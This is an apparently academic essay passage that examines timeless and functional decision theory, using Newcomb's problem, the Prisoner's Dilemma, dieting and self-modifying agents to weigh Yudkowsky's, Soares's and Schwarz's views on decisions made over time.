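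Yudkowsky's preference for a method that always gives the same answer makes most sense for problems in which it doesn't matter when you decide, provided that you end up doing the same thing. Newcomb's problem is like this, because the Predictor foresees a choice made on the spot as easily as one made last year. A diet is like this too, since refusing dessert has the same effect on a dieter's weight whether she decided at breakfast or when the waiter came. But whether she refuses at all does depend on when she decides, and Yudkowsky's condition doesn't cover that, because it takes her act as given.

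The output of a computation also has no date. The product of 678 and 987 was 669,186 before anyone built a calculator. Yudkowsky similarly describes the kind of choice an agent makes in a given problem as a timeless fact about her.

He also draws on relativity, in which physicists picture all events, past and future, as parts of a single unchanging spacetime. He concludes that we shouldn't speak of decisions as changing the future, because the future turns out only one way and our decisions help determine which. But he is willing to say that an object changes from one time to another. An egg may be whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. He would represent this with two variables, one for each time, and he regards the claim that both describe the same egg as a further judgement.

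Leong was right about the word "timeless", since none of these meanings implies that agents stay the same. A causal graph can easily include a dieter who refuses on Monday and eats on Thursday. But if Monday's dieter and Thursday's are two variables, someone still has to show that the same computation determines both. The critics doubt that it does, and explaining the word doesn't address that doubt.

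In his account of self-control, Yudkowsky imagines Mary, who gets a grip on herself and feels that she has altered her future. He thinks she has changed her prediction of it instead. Someone who joins a gym on 1 January and now expects to be fit by June has also made a new prediction, which may be wrong.

Taking the computation out of time can also have strange results, as Wolfgang Schwarz argues about FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His example is a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would quite possibly not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that. One of Schwarz's readers objected that this leads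 to an infinite regress, since the father must have had the same reason to have children, and the grandfather before him. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the link between father and son to be certain. A timeless agent might avoid the problem by treating its own existence as known.

### Approximating an ideal

Leong's other answer treats the theory as an ideal, which is common practice. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment it could be in, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. The definition leaves out the computation this would require. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also considered versions with limits on program length and computation time.

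TDT is closer to real agents than AIXI is. Yudkowsky added nodes for computations because people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who did would already know the product of 678 and 987 and wouldn't need a node for it. She would also know her own decision in advance, which would make it hard to decide. A timeless agent imagines her computation returning each available answer, although it can return only one. The other answers describe impossible worlds, and she can take those worlds seriously only because she doesn't yet know which ones are impossible.

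But Yudkowsky doesn't specify how she should assign probabilities to computations she hasn't finished, which an agent with little time to think needs to do. Schwarz has a similar complaint about FDT. An agent who follows it has to suppose that a mathematical function returns an answer it doesn't actually return, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what else would then be true. For example, they don't explain how to tell whether the function's answer about tomorrow's cheese would also be different if it had returned "refuse" for tonight's dessert. Schwarz points out that if the other answers can change, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

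A numerical example illustrates Worley's point about approximation. Suppose two people who reason in similar ways play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Let r be the probability that the second player makes the same choice as the first, and suppose this correlation comes from their similar reasoning, so that TDT takes it into account. Cooperating is then worth 3r to the first player, and betraying is worth r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r. She should cooperate if r is above two-thirds.

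Suppose that r is really 0.5, but she doesn't know how to estimate it, so she treats the other player as an exact copy. She cooperates, expecting 3, and gets 1.5 on average. A causal theorist in her place would betray and average 2.5. She has misapplied TDT, which allows for imperfect links, but she followed it as well as she could, and a cruder theory would have earned her more.

Approximations don't always fail like this. Exact Bayesian updating can also require too much computation, but *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports that several approximate methods are still better than not modelling uncertainty this way at all. Those methods preserve a rough estimate of the uncertainty, whereas the player above discarded hers. People who use TDT for their diets often discard theirs too. For example, the simple version alkjash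 started from amounts to setting r at 1.

### Deciding before you know everything

Jessica Taylor addressed Leong's doubt in a comment on the same post. She wrote that a logically updateless agent will commit to a policy early in logical time if this increases its expected utility, so that even predictors with little computing power will know what it will do. Logical time is the order in which reasoning reaches its conclusions, not clock time. An agent is logically updateless if it chooses its policy without relying on conclusions it will reach later, just as an ordinary updateless agent chooses without relying on later observations.

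Suppose a player needs a million steps to think through Newcomb's problem, but the Predictor can follow only the first hundred. If she decides within those hundred steps to take only box B and sticks to that decision, she is as easy to predict as someone who doesn't think at all, and she can expect the same $990,000. But she has to choose her policy knowing very little. If the sum in box A takes a thousand steps to work out and turns out to be $5 million, she will already have committed herself to leaving it behind.

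An early commitment is like one of Holton's resolutions in that it works only if the agent doesn't reopen the question, even though her reasons for reopening it may be better than her reasons for making the commitment. So Taylor's answer shows how an agent can be predictable, but Worley's agents, who revise how they decide as they learn, would have to stop revising in some cases, and work out which cases those are while they still know little.

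Some of what an agent learns can't be part of an early policy. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models agents who discover new distinctions among their options. In one example, an arborist has been considering whether to split a resource. She could then look more closely and see that she might give a baker either the rind or the fruit, but she has to estimate whether looking is worth the trouble before she knows what she will find. An updateless agent's policy is supposed to cover every situation, but the agent can't assign an act to a situation she hasn't thought of. She could adopt a general rule for dealing with surprises, though she would have to work out what it implied as each one came up.

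### What a decision theory is for

How much these limits matter depends on what people want from a decision theory. They may want a standard of rational choice, a design for an agent to be built, or a description of how people choose and advice on choosing better.

| Use of the theory | What would count against TDT |
|---|---|
| **Standard of rationality** | It recommends something that is clearly irrational |
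| **Design for an agent** | Agents with another design do better |
| **Description of people** | People don't choose in that way |
| **Advice** | People who try to follow it do worse than people who try something else |

The idealisation reply protects TDT as a standard. The mistakes people make when adding up long columns of figures are no evidence against arithmetic. Similarly, if a dieter gives in on Thursday, that is no evidence that TDT was wrong about what she should have done. The reply is less helpful when what someone should do now depends on how he will change, as it did when Professor Procrastinate had to answer the editor.

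TDT and its relatives may still be wrong as standards for other reasons. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face such a threat again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, since she has already been threatened, though he admits he can't prove this from premises both sides would accept.

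He grants that selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he thinks this is relevant to an engineer choosing what to build, and doesn't show which act is rational for someone facing a blackmailer. Even the engineer could instead build an agent that follows CDT but is too proud to pay blackmailers, or one that cares about others and so cooperates with them. She also can't ignore change. If the agent will keep learning after she builds it, she needs to know what it will become, and an ideal that leaves this out is an incomplete design.

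Mowshowitz, Pollock and alkjash all use TDT as advice, for example on losing weight. Defenders of the theory can reply that it describes an ideal agent, but this doesn't justify using it as advice, because readers want to know what to do on evenings when they are tired, hungry or discouraged. An ideal agent's choice on such an evening may still be worth knowing, but it has to be weighed against other methods, such as commitment contracts or leaving the house by another route.

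The theory also had something to do with describing people. Yudkowsky tried Newcomb's problem and his soda example on four friends who hadn't heard of them. Three took one box, and all four ended up choosing vanilla, though one first said chocolate. He thought a good hypothesis about human decision-making should explain such answers, which evidential decision theory can't do. He also suggested that these friends' past and future selves might not be in conflict, because what they chose in the moment was what they would have committed to beforehand.

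That is a claim about how people behave over time, based on a sample that Yudkowsky calls small. Neither puzzle tested whether his friends could resist something they wanted more as it came closer. He mentions diets to illustrate an ability that people don't have, asking the reader to imagine that humans, surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies, have evolved a capacity for resolutions that carry through automatically, with no chance to reconsider.

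### Agents that would rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky says more about changes that an agent would choose. He calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. For example, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) might be able to edit her own program and expect to play Newcomb's game next week. If she leaves the program alone, she will take both boxes and get $1,000. If she adds an exception that makes her take only box B, the Predictor will examine the edited program and fill the box, and she will get $1,000,000. CDT recommends the edit because it causes the Predictor to fill the box, but after making it she no longer follows CDT in every case.

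A theory that recommends its own replacement is unstable, because an agent who trusts it and is able to change will stop using it. The causal agent also needs advance notice. If she first hears of the game after the Predictor has filled the boxes, she sees no point in editing her algorithm. Yudkowsky contrasts her with an agent called Gloria, who works out which choice brings the best results to those who make it, and then makes that choice. On decision-determined problems, Gloria never wishes for a different algorithm and doesn't need to commit herself in advance.

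Yudkowsky doesn't think every theory with this defect is irrational. In one of his examples, a superintelligence threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless the woman picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. If she could rewrite herself, she should add an exception for that occasion, whatever theory she followed before. This is why he limits the test to decision-determined problems. Passing the test doesn't make a theory good, either. He jokes that someone who always chooses the alphabetically first option would never switch theories, because no decision theory comes before "alphabetical".

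Causal theorists can also reject the test. The philosopher James Joyce imagined Rachel, who takes the money she can see but admits that she would be richer if she were the type to refuse it. According to Joyce, she is wishing for the options that such people have, which doesn't commit her to thinking that refusing is rational. Yudkowsky replies that she wishes only to be someone who takes one box, for whatever reason. This is the original disagreement about Newcomb's problem, so reflective consistency will mainly appeal to people who already lean towards taking one box.

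Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only changes that an agent has reason to make. A dieter who eats dessert on Thursday usually does so because she is tired or the dessert is close, not because she has concluded that another algorithm would serve her better. An ideal timeless agent has no reason to rewrite herself on the problems Yudkowsky considers, but tiredness or habit can still change a real one.

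Yudkowsky leaves little room for resolutions that fail, because he defines an agent's decision as what she ends up doing, not what she resolves to do along the way. He once knew a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station. The rabbi considered this acceptable as long as he intended to buy gas when he turned in and then changed his mind. Yudkowsky assumes that the Predictor isn't fooled by intentions like this. If something like a seizure sometimes makes an agent act differently from how she decided, he treats it as a chance event after the decision.

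By this definition, someone who sincerely resolves on Monday to give up dessert but chooses to eat it on Thursday was always someone who would eat dessert that Thursday. The definition is convenient for analysing predictors, which are concerned with what she will do. But it means that her resolution on Monday was not yet her decision about Thursday.

### The algorithm and the rest of the person

Nate Soares suggests a way for the person to change while the algorithm stays the same. He thinks of himself as a longer calculation that contains his decision algorithm. He says he can't control the past himself, but the algorithm can control what happens after each of its instances, including those that ran before he did. On this view, he could become older, hungrier or more spiteful and still reach the same answer to Newcomb's problem, because the algorithm doesn't use any of those details.

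Soares admits that this describes some people better than others. Someone who is still wavering over Newcomb's problem has a messy procedure that depends on her personality and on the arguments she has just heard, so there is much less difference between her and her algorithm. Most people who struggle with diets are probably more like her than like Soares. He says, though, that a person can keep the rest of herself out of a decision by reducing it to a simple, abstract problem. Mowshowitz did something like this when he asked whether the garlic knots were worth their effect on his weight. But a dieter has to do this when temptation, such as the smell of garlic, makes it hardest.

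Soares also holds that anyone who thinks she can choose something other than what her algorithm selects has misidentified the part of her that makes decisions. So if a dieter identifies on Monday with an algorithm that refuses dessert, but chooses to eat dessert on Thursday, she was wrong on Monday about which algorithm was hers. On this view, no lapse could count as a change in her real algorithm. But she can only find out which algorithm is hers by seeing what she does, so she can't take reassurance from this view on Monday.

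One can always find a computation that stays the same by making it large enough. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that if an agent revises itself by computable steps, a single fixed machine with the same resources can simulate the whole process, however many revisions there are. If people change in computable ways, a dieter and all her changes of mind could count as one fixed computation that takes everything that happens to her as input. But that computation covers her entire history, including Monday's refusal and Thursday's dessert, and runs only once. TDT links one evening to another because the same computation runs on both, so it cannot link her evenings through a computation that runs once across all of them.
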